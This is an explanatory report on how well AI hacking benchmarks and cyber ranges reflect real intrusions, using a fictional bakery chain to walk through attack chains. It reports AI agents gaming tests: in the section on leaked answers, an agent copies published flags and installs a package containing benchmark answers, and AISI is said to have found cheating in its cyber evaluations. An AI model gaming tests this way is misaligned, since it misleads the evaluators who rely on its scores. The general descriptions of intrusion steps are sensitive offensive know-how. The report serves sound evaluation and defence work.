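# How well AI hacking tests represent real cyberattacks

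## What an AI hacking test is, and what a real intrusion involves

An AI hacking test is a controlled exercise in which testers give an AI model a task that a hacker might face and record how far it gets. The task may be a small puzzle with one hidden answer or a simulated office network with dozens of machines. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and governments run them to learn what new models can do.

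On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, although the network's designers had planted no route for them to find. Whether this result means the same models could break into a real company depends on how much of a real break-in the test includes.

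### A break-in, step by step

Tollgate Bakeries is a fictional company with 600 employees, four factories and a small IT department, and a criminal group is about to hold it to ransom. Security specialists call the ordered steps of such an intrusion, from finding a target to reaching the attacker's goal, an attack chain. A widely used version from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven stages. ATT&CK, a public catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, is more detailed and sorts attacker behaviour under 15 goals. The current edition lists 227 techniques for reaching those goals in company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Six steps are enough to describe the attack on Tollgate.

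The group first chooses a target. Tollgate has done nothing to attract attention, but criminals after money can try many companies and break into the ones with weak defences. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study of security incidents, found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers already use, and that the median full fix took 43 days. A spy agency that wants one particular firm's secrets cannot switch to an easier target.

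Next the group has to get in. It can exploit a flaw in software that faces the internet, such as Tollgate's remote-access server, or log in with an employee's password that leaked in another company's breach. It can also trick someone into giving it access, which is called social engineering. Examples are a false login page sent by email (phishing) and a phone call to the IT help desk from someone posing as a factory manager who has lost his phone. Verizon attributes 31% of breaches to software flaws, 16% to phishing, 13% to stolen credentials and 6% to pretexting, where the attacker invents a story to win someone's trust. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), which covers only cases handled by the incident-response firm Mandiant, gives a similar 32% for software flaws but puts phone calls second at 11%, ahead of email phishing at 6%. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes groups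 that target help desks to get past the second login check.

The group can also get its access from criminals who specialise in breaking into many companies and passing the access on. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, an earlier compromise was the most common way in, at 30%. The median time from the first break-in to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the two groups now tend to work together from the start.

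However they got in, the attackers now control one machine or account inside Tollgate's network, called a foothold. This usually gives them limited access. An ordinary account on one server cannot read the payroll or switch off the backups, so they look for a way to gain more privileges, such as an administrator's password in a forgotten file.

The attackers then move between machines. Without a map of the network, they must work out how the machines are connected, which server matters and which passwords work where. Much of this work is tedious, and much of it leads nowhere. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's test networks, Ghanem (2025) called attacking a corporate network "very open ended" and said that chains of flaws may lead to nothing.

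Attackers also have to stay unnoticed throughout, because one alert administrator can cut them off. They hide among normal activity, disable security tools and leave themselves a way back in. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, and the median espionage intrusion for 122. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases and heard about the intrusion from the attackers in another 14%.

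The group reaches its goal when it copies Tollgate's customer contracts, deletes the backups, encrypts the servers and leaves a ransom note. Tollgate learns of the intrusion from the note. Verizon found ransomware in 48% of breaches. A spy would have copied the files without leaving a note.

Some of these steps are much harder than others. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls a step where attackers tend to get stuck a bottleneck. It argues that tests should concentrate on bottlenecks, because AI changes the danger most when it makes a hard step easy. For example, a model that writes perfect phishing emails is not much use to a gang that can never get beyond the first machine it breaks into.

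### How one test attempt runs

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which acts over many steps by running commands and reading the results. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) cautions that a benchmark score describes performance under fixed conditions, including the choice of scaffold.

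The testers begin an attempt by starting the target machines, usually in isolation, and giving the agent its own machine. The agent's machine often runs Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with hacking tools.

The prompt then states the goal and the starting point, and it may include much more. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offered three levels of help on simulated company networks. At the lowest level, the agent got one network address. The next level added a map of the network, and the highest also identified specific flaws and gave hints. More concrete hints raised the best system's success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%. The model and the networks were the same, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows what was in the prompt.

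The agent then works in a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. The attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, gives up or uses up its token budget, which limits how much text it may read and write. A token is a word or part of a word. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes attempts on one AISI network with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. When the record of an attempt becomes too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold condenses the earlier part.

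Finally, a program scores the attempt. If the goal was to find a hidden string, the program compares the agent's answer with the correct one, which is quick and reliable but gives no credit for partial progress. On larger networks, testers count progress instead. The AISI network, for example, has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. A careful scoring program also verifies the agent's claims. The one that Liu and colleagues built checks whether evidence from the run supports the success the agent reports. The testers then reset the machines and start again, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

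### Five kinds of test, from least to most realistic

Knowledge questions are the simplest kind of test. The model answers questions about protocols, malware or defences, but does not attack a system. These tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that on their own they may not reflect an attacker's more advanced skills.

In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the agent attacks a small system with a deliberate weakness, which it must exploit to reach a hidden string called the flag. Human players invented these puzzles for competitions. *PACEbench* (2025) objects that they rest on an "assumption of guilt", meaning that the agent knows from the start that the target is vulnerable, while the gang outside Tollgate does not.

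Some tests ask the agent to reproduce known flaws in real software instead of solving a puzzle. The agent gets a program with a documented weakness and has to trigger it or turn it into a working attack. The software tends to be messy, as real software is, but the task normally ends once the agent has done this, with no wider network to explore.

A cyber range is a network of several simulated machines, built for attack or defence exercises. AISI describes its ranges as attack chains that begin "at the point of initial network access", an arrangement testers call assumed compromise. Ghanem said the institute chose this because attackers have many ways to get in, and it is interested in what an agent can do afterwards.

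Live systems are real machines that somebody depends on, and testers attack them with the owner's permission. Companies already hire people to do this, which is called penetration testing. Some tests come close to these conditions without touching anyone's working network. The security firm Irregular gives agents current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that the model solved 86 of 226 such challenges, while its predecessor solved 34.

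| Kind of test | Steps of the intrusion it covers | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | None in practice; questions can touch on any step | All action |
| CTF | Exploiting a flaw, as in getting in or gaining privileges | Choosing a target, moving through a large network, staying unnoticed |
| Reproduction of known flaws | Getting in through a software flaw; sometimes gaining privileges | Everything after the flaw works |
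| Cyber range | Gaining privileges, moving between machines, reaching the goal; sometimes getting in | Choosing a target, deceiving people, often staying unnoticed |
| Live systems | Potentially every step | Whatever the owner forbids |

Two other methods do not fit on this ladder. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with AI than without it, and forecasting studies predict how a model will change the cost or frequency of attacks.

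Of the skills in the table, tests cover staying unnoticed least well. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and similarly concluded that testers had concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected evasion and persistence, the skills that keep an attacker inside a system.

### Who runs the tests, and for what decisions

Developers test their own models to decide whether to release them and with what safeguards. OpenAI has a written threshold, "Critical", for its most dangerous level of hacking ability. One way for a model to reach it is to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. When early tests of Astra, then an upcoming model, could not rule out that level, OpenAI stepped up its testing of safeguards and security controls. Because the threshold concerns real, well-defended systems, someone had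 to judge how far the test results applied to them.

Governments want independent assessments of AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's role as finding risks before models reach the public, and says that it switches off some safety filters to do so. This safeguards-off testing measures the most a model can do, which may be more than the public version will do. AISI has also tested jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI. Ghanem said that the institute chose automated tests early on partly because it gets only a short time with a model before release. He said the results are used to inform regulation and large policy decisions, and to advise defenders on what to watch for.

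Test results also lead to public warnings. After the December 2026 result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed every organisation in the country in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported the message as a call to reassess resilience now. A year earlier, the UK government (2025) had noted that AISI's findings came from "controlled tests, not real-world use". A warning can be sensible on such evidence, because waiting for the first real attack risks serious harm, but it rests on an inference from test results to real attacks.

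### Two ways for a result to mislead

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that its makers say it measures. When a model solves a puzzle from a public hacking competition, the answer may have been in its training data, because players like to publish their solutions, as Ghanem pointed out. If it was, the test may have measured memory instead of hacking ability, even though the model submitted the correct flag. Cheating also undermines construct validity, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

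External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model took over a small simulated company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. The hacking was genuine, but the network had no active defenders (people or programs that watch for attacks and respond), and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

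In both examples, the score overstates what an attacker could do with the model because the test is easier than a real intrusion. Most of the shortcuts described above have the same effect: the guaranteed flaw, the foothold provided in advance, and the missing defenders.

A test can also be harder than a real attack. The agent has to attack the one network in front of it, while Tollgate's attackers could drop a difficult company and try the next. A real intruder can also phone the help desk, which the agent cannot do, and once inside can write to colleagues from a stolen account, which Ghanem said AISI's ranges did not test. Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's range for industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-IT part, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial controls. Every attempt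 also stops when the token budget runs out. AISI allowed 100 million tokens on its ranges and expected the model to do better with more, which a well-funded attacker could buy.

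## Single hacking challenges: what a captured flag shows

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is the smallest test in which an agent attacks a target, and for several years it was the usual one. By late 2026, most public CTFs were too easy for the best models, but the format's older faults matter more for interpreting a score because new, harder challenges can have them too.

### From competition puzzle to benchmark

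*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Some involve breaking weak encryption or attacking a website, and others involve working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

Each puzzle comes with a short description, some files and a program that checks the answer. In one, the target is a website that asks for one-time passwords at login. The agent gets a copy of the site's code and the address of a running version. The code reveals a username and password and has a bug that lets an attacker skip the one-time passwords. The copy contains only a dummy flag, so the agent has to attack the running version to get the real one. The correct flag scores 1 and any other answer scores 0.

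The researchers measured each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, and they predicted quite well which puzzles the models of 2024 could solve. Without help, none of these models solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. To give partial credit, the researchers also broke the puzzles into smaller questions, such as which file contains the login details. Happe and Cito (2025) object in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* that such questions guide the agent and so change the performance being measured.

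Zhang and colleagues also wrote a working solution for every puzzle, so testers know that an agent's failure isn't due to a broken puzzle. They intended Cybench to remain relevant for years, but it did so for less than two. According to the website AI World, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 17% of it, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all of it on the first attempt. Anthropic had already called the benchmark "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" when it released an earlier model.

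### What the puzzle leaves out

Tollgate's attackers face several difficulties that a CTF player does not. Removing them usually makes the test easier than real work, but not always.

The gang first had to find Tollgate among many companies that weren't worth its time. A CTF player is given the target's address, which makes the challenge easier, but can't switch to another target, which can make it harder.

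The gang may also spend ten hours on a server that has no usable flaw. A CTF player knows there is a way in, which makes the puzzle easier, perhaps more than anything else on this list. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much such knowledge helps. It tested whether agents could trigger known flaws in real programs. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 triggered about 9% of the flaws when given a short description of each, but only 3.5% without the descriptions. Real work can be harder still, since every program in the experiment did contain a flaw.

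CTFs also don't penalize false alarms, since a wrong answer scores the same zero as no answer. In real software, much of what looks like a flaw turns out to be harmless, and somebody has to spend time finding that out. An agent that reports ten flaws, nine of them imaginary, wastes a defender's time, and an attacker who tries all ten risks being noticed. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, argues that tests should also measure the false-positive rate. CTFs are also easier because the flag confirms that the agent has finished, whereas nothing comparable confirms that an attacker has stolen the right files.

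Most of a company's network is irrelevant to an attacker. Tollgate, for example, has printers, tills in the factory shops and probably a forgotten server. Happe and Cito reviewed 16 papers on hacking agents, and all but two gave the agent a single machine to attack. This makes the agent's job easier because it has nothing else to explore. Some puzzle designers add other difficulties, such as deliberately confusing code, which can make a puzzle harder to hack than an ordinary office server.

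Mistakes have few consequences for a CTF player. If an attack crashes the target, the testers can restart it. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of flaws in web applications, even counts knocking a site offline as a success. A gang trying to copy Tollgate's contracts unnoticed would badly hurt its chances by taking the website down in the first hour, because the outage would draw attention. CTF challenges are also easier than real attacks in this respect, and the difference grows as defenders become more alert.

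### Which flaws the testers pick

Even if every task in a benchmark were as hard as real work, the score could still be misleading, because it is a percentage of the tasks that the testers chose. If they chose flaws that were easy to set up or made a good demonstration, the agent may do much worse on the flaws in companies' real systems.

Zhu and colleagues designed CVE-Bench to avoid hand-picking flaws. They considered the entries published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of software flaws. They kept the 40 that were rated critical (at least 9 out of 10 for severity), affected free and open-source web applications, and could be reproduced in the laboratory. Setting up each one, with a working attack to prove that the flaw was real, took 5 to 24 hours of work.

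The agent could succeed in any of eight ways, such as reading a secret table in the database or logging in as the administrator. In one setting it received the catalogue's description of the flaw, while in the other it had to find the flaw itself.

In the talk *CVE-Bench*, Kang (2025), one of the benchmark's creators, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o exploited up to about 15% of the flaws when given the description and about 10% without it. Earlier test sets had suggested about 60%. Kang, whose own laboratory had done some of the earlier work, questioned whether those sets were representative.

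CVE-Bench is not a random sample of real targets either. It contains no commercial software, so it is weak evidence about a product like Tollgate's remote-access server. It also leaves out flaws that the researchers could not reproduce, which were probably harder to exploit than the rest. A flaw's severity rating depends partly on how easy it is to exploit, so critical flaws should be easier than average. The 10% therefore applied to critical, reproducible flaws in free web software from about six weeks of 2024, and the figure for all flaws may well have been lower.

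These scores are now out of date. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, from a run on 34 of the 40 tasks. That run used the original version of the benchmark, in which later auditors found faults that newer versions correct, so the exact figure is somewhat doubtful. But the 2025 scores also came from the original version, so the faults alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 13% to 90% in less than a year.

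### Known flaws in real programs

CyberGym addresses the sampling problem by using a large sample. Wang and colleagues collected 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects, including widely used software for encryption, video and networking. A Google service had found the flaws by feeding programs large amounts of random input until something broke.

In the standard setting, Level 1, the agent gets the program's source code from before the fix, a running copy and a description of the flaw. The description is typically 24 words long and includes details such as the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. The agent has to write an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. It can make repeated attempts and read the error messages from each.

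The code is realistic. A typical project has more than 1,100 files and nearly 390,000 lines, almost all of them irrelevant to the flaw. But someone else has already found the flaw, and the agent only has to prove that it exists. The task also ends when the program crashes, whereas an attacker using such a flaw against Tollgate would have to turn the crash into control of the machine, which can be much harder. And the benchmark covers mainly memory errors in C and C++ programs, so it doesn't test whether an agent can exploit stolen passwords or badly configured servers.

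When CyberGym appeared in June 2025, the best combinations of model and scaffold scored about 20%. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, and by August, according to depthfirst, several companies were claiming more than 90%. Tech Jacks Solutions warns that some of the early scores come from a 300-task subset and are not directly comparable with results on the full set. depthfirst also found that some of the remaining failures came from mismatched descriptions or faults in the checking, and concluded that the difference between 90% and 95% may mean little.

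Members of the same research group then removed the description in a new benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which requires the agent to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of the flaws when the testers supplied an input that triggered them, but completed only 19.2% of the tasks when it had to find the flaws itself. On a larger version of the benchmark, the newer GPT-5.4 scored 87.1% with the input and 65.9% without it. Finding the flaw was the hard part for the older model, and the difference between the two scores was much smaller for the newer one.

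In most of its successes, GPT-5.4 found a different flaw from the one the testers had in mind. Its repair fixed the intended flaw in only 22.2% of the tasks. Counting the others as successes too seems right for judging attackers, who do not care which flaw lets them in.

Some evidence also suggests that CyberGym scores predict performance on software outside the benchmark. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects without pointing them to a particular flaw. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unreported flaws, and GPT-5, which had done better on the benchmark, found 22. The researchers took this as a sign that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real ability. The comparison covers only two models, but the flaws they found were real and had not been planted for the test.

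### When the answers leak

Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when its answers, such as published CTF solutions, appear in a model's training data. An agent with web access can also look up the answers during the test.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) avoided this problem by entering agents in live competitions, whose puzzles had no published solutions yet. All the agents played through one team account so they would not crowd the human scoreboard. Software between the agents and the competition kept each agent's progress separate and passed on only the first correct flag for each puzzle.

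The researchers tested three models, each in two scaffolds, in five live competitions during 2025. They then ran the same agents on 180 puzzles from competitions between 2017 and 2023. The agents solved 14.4% of the older puzzles and 6.3% of the live ones.

Next, they gave one agent web search, and its success rate on the old puzzles rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The researchers could see how from the logs, where they counted 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of them, the agent copied the flag from a published source. In one case it installed a software package containing the answers to the entire benchmark. Human players search the web too, so a test without search would also be unrealistic, but for old puzzles a search can turn up the answer itself.

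It is hard to say how much of the gap between old and live puzzles comes from leaked answers. The two groups of competitions had similar public difficulty ratings, but Lee and colleagues call these ratings a coarse measure and do not claim to have separated difficulty from contamination. They also told an agent to rely on its own reasoning and not on what it had learned about the puzzle in training, and its success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. The drop is some evidence that leaked answers had helped, but an agent given that instruction might also hold back legitimate knowledge. Reassuringly, the three models finished in the same order on the old puzzles as on the live ones.

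For known software flaws, the evidence of contamination was weak until recently. Wang and colleagues compared flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Shi and colleagues also found no significant difference with newer models. But the groups of new flaws in CyberGym were small, between 88 and 142 for each model, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

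A larger gap appeared in 2026, on a harder task. Epoch AI describes ExploitBench as a set of 41 already patched flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The agent has to get from the flaw towards full control, with the browser's protections switched on. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% for the model. Because old flaws might have been in the training data, OpenAI also built a version from 20 flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39% on that version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% under looser limits.

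Contamination may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI notes that some of the new flaws may not allow a full attack, in which case nobody could score 100%. Still, 39% is the better guide to how Astra would do on flaws it has not seen. During this test, the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it cannot have memorised.

### Winning competitions

Leaked answers don't fully explain agents' scores, because some agents also do very well in new competitions. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports how an agent of the same name (CAI), built by the Spanish company Alias Robotics, performed in five competitions in 2025. At Neurogrid, CAI captured 41 of 45 flags, finished first of 155 teams and won $50,000. In a contest on industrial systems run by the security firm Dragos, it briefly led more than 1,000 teams and finished sixth, although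 the company had stopped it halfway through. In the largest competition, with 8,129 teams, it ranked 22nd when the company stopped it after three hours, and 859th at the end. The paper concludes that puzzle competitions are "a solved game" for well-built agents.

These results should be discounted somewhat, and not only because the company sells the agent. The paper cites Neurogrid as proof that CAI is 20 times as fast as human teams, but it describes the entrants in that event as AI teams. CAI performed strongly in the Dragos contest, but it had human help. A companion paper, *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), explains that people fetched the challenges, submitted the flags and gave the agent minimal hints. CAI also took every official hint and lost points for doing so.

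In one of the Dragos puzzles, the player had to find a flag inside a suspicious program without running it, and a hint mentioned "string theory". CAI took the hint literally, searched the program's text strings for the word "flag" and had the answer in under seven minutes. This was good CTF play and worth 400 points, but an attacker looking for Tollgate's contracts could not find them by searching for the word "flag".

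Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues themselves give much the same warning. They write that winning CTFs does not guarantee equal success in real environments, where alerts are ambiguous, false positives pile up and opponents adapt. They also blame researchers, apparently including themselves, for optimising agents to capture flags, which has made the agents exceptionally good at that task. They propose switching to attack-and-defence competitions, in which each team also has to protect its own machines.

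Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra fit the warning. The model solved more than twice as many of the firm's challenges as its predecessor, but on evasion, or staying unnoticed, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the earlier model. Someone who looked only at the exploitation results would have expected progress on evasion too.

High scores also make it hard to compare models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes how this confused people in 2026. Scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum, so the two models looked similar, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing working attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that CTFs may be approaching saturation. Harder tests may help only briefly. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), where agents have to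 find and patch security bugs, the best model had reached 80% by November.

### What the puzzles are still good for

Testers still use CTFs despite these faults, partly because they are cheap to run. Running an agent on all 1,507 CyberGym tasks cost Wang and colleagues about $3,000 in model fees, or roughly $2 a task. At that price, testers can repeat a test for every new model and use enough tasks that a few lucky or unlucky attempts hardly affect the result.

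Other researchers can also repeat the test. Happe and Cito found that studies which reused public CTFs were easier to reproduce. Of the six benchmarks in their review that were built from scratch, only one was publicly available, and three were documented too vaguely to rebuild. Scoring is exact, so nobody has to judge whether the agent got in.

The best argument for small puzzles is that they isolate skills, which realistic targets often don't do. Happe and Cito describe a case from Happe's own work in which researchers first tested models on a single practice machine with many flaws, and the models kept taking the same easy routes. The researchers had to build a separate machine for each type of flaw to learn anything about the others. An agent that breaks into a large network may likewise have used one skill repeatedly, so its success is weak evidence that it has others.

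This is a good defence of CTFs as tests of components. Zhang and colleagues go a little further and argue that carefully chosen CTFs can be effective proxies for real hacking. Their argument is strongest when a model fails. A model that cannot exploit a flaw it knows exists is unlikely to exploit one at Tollgate, provided that the testers gave it decent tools and a reasonable budget. In 2024 this inference was useful for every leading model. The strongest models now solve the old public challenges, so it applies mainly to weaker models and to newly written challenges.

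A captured flag shows only that the agent can carry out one step when that step is guaranteed to be possible. Zhang and colleagues note that a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge typically tests a single skill, while a real attack may chain several flaws together.

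## Simulated company networks: what they add and what they lack

A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine individual flaws into a complete attack. The agent faces a network instead of one machine, and what it learns on one server may only become useful many hours later on another. This makes the test much closer to an attack on a real company, but the remaining differences still matter, and some make the test harder than a real attack.

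### What a network tests that a puzzle cannot

Suppose an agent attacks a copy of Tollgate's network and finds a database password in an old script on the first server. The password doesn't work on anything nearby, but it would work on the payroll database, which the agent reaches a thousand commands later. To get in, the agent has to recognise that the password is worth keeping, retain it when the scaffold condenses the record, and think of trying it on the payroll database. An agent that cannot do this will not get far inside a company's network, even though none of it is hacking in the narrow sense.

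Recovering from mistakes also matters more in a simulated network than in a puzzle. An agent that ruins a puzzle loses a few minutes, but in a network it can lock an account it needs, cut its own connection to a machine, or use half its budget on a server that gets it no closer to its goal. It then has to notice the problem and carry on from a situation the designers may never have foreseen.

Because a range tests all of this at once, it is hard to tell why an agent failed. An agent that stalls halfway may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a record of the agent's progress does not show which of these was the cause.

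The same comparison weakly suggests that the two abilities are partly separate. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On short hacking tasks it did as well as the best models released four months earlier, but on the ranges it only matched a model almost seven months older. On The Last Ones, a 32-step range, it kept pace with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

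### The arithmetic of a long attack

Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, the agent succeeds at each with the same probability p, and each step's result doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing the attack is then p^32, which is about 52% when p is 98%, 19% when p is 95%, and 3% when p is 90%. An agent that fails one task in twenty would score very well on a set of puzzles but would fail this attack about four times out of five.

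Models with similar scores on single challenges can therefore perform very differently on simulated networks. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. But a model with a 94% chance of completing each step has only a 14% chance of completing 32 independent steps. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, Sol failed every attempt and Astra succeeded in every completed run. Reliability is probably only part of the reason, because Zero Energy also required original research that Sol may have been unable to do.

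The formula underestimates an agent's success when it can retry steps. A weaker agent with an 80% chance of passing each step would complete fewer than one attack in a thousand if it had one try per step. With three independent tries per step, it would pass each step 99.2% of the time and complete the attack about 77% of the time. A second route also raises the chance of success. An agent that can't guess one employee's password may find another account that gives access to the same machine.

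But retrying helps only if the agent failed through bad luck. An agent that does not know how to attack a certain service will probably get stuck there on every run. Each step can also affect later ones. An administrator's password found at step 9 may make the next five steps trivial, and a wrong idea of the network at step 3 may spoil everything after it.

So p^32 is a poor way to predict how a particular agent will do, but it is more useful for explaining why progress on ranges can look sudden. Under the same assumptions, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% doubles the chance of completing the attack, from 30% to 60%.

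### The Last Ones and the industrial range

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company network with weak defences. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the designers arranged its flaws so that each of the 32 steps leads towards the next. Testers call a deliberate route like this a planted path. AISI's second range has seven steps and ends in an industrial control system, the kind of computer equipment that would run the ovens in Tollgate's factories. The security company SpecterOps designed and built these ranges, according to an AISI statement in the company's *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

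With a planted path, testers know that the attack is possible, so they can learn something about the agent from a failure. They can also count how many steps it completed. But designers can only plant flaws they already know about, so an agent can follow the path with known techniques. Like a CTF player, it can also rely on a way through existing.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The best single run reached 22 steps. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

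Counting steps makes this progress look greater than it was. The best run completed 69% of the steps in The Last Ones, but the study estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. These time estimates are rough, since AISI's later comparison of open-weight models gives about 20 hours for the same range.

In April 2026, AISI reported the first complete attacks on The Last Ones, by Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to succeed, in 2 of 10 runs according to gentic.news, though *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports 3 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and became the first model to complete the industrial range, in 3 of 10.

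Ten runs are too few to read much into the rise from 3 to 6, since a model with a true success rate of 45% is about as likely to score 3 as 6. The change from no complete attacks to several is much firmer evidence, because no run in the earlier study had got past 22 steps. In the industrial simulation, the earlier version had got stuck in the office part, which left its ability on the industrial part untested. The newer version completed both parts.

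### Zero Energy: a network without a planted path

By then, the main doubt about The Last Ones was whether a model could do anything similar in a network nobody had prepared for it. AISI built Zero Energy to find out. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a simulated company with three separate Windows directories, one for its offices, one for managing the network and one for research. A directory holds accounts and controls what each account can do, so an attacker who takes over the office directory does not automatically control research. Administrators use special workstations, machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and security software runs on the computers.

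The agent started on its own Kali Linux machine, connected to the network but without a network username or password. Its goal was to take control of the Windows systems in the research directory. As proof, it had to recover the hash, or scrambled form, of the chief administrator's password. The models received only this objective.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11, and a twelfth ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that this compares passing a test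 with building one. The comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

How the models got in is at least as important as how often they did. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, where it would have been harder to observe because an agent on a planted path has less reason to invent anything.

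A network can have an attack path even if nobody planted one. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's technical report, describes the network as having "no intentionally planted route to compromise". The team had modelled likely threats, and experts had reviewed the security design, but a design review can't prove that a network is secure or catch a mistake that someone makes later while setting up the machines. At least one route did exist, and the models found it. Attackers of real companies are in much the same position, since they also have to find flaws that nobody planted.

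Leaving out the path also makes failure harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI would not have known whether the models were too weak or the task was impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures became informative only after the Astra models succeeded. Thesis9 reports that, even then, AISI acknowledged Sol might have got in with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

All 23 completed runs succeeded, so the models' success rate on this network is clearly high, though not necessarily 100%. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would still succeed in 12 out of 12 runs about 7% of the time. The larger problem is that every run attacked the same network, Zero Energy. The runs are good evidence that the models can break into it repeatedly, but much weaker evidence of what share of other well-designed networks they could break into. Zero Energy had an unusual weakness, which could have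 helped the models in all 23 runs.

### Easier or harder than a real company?

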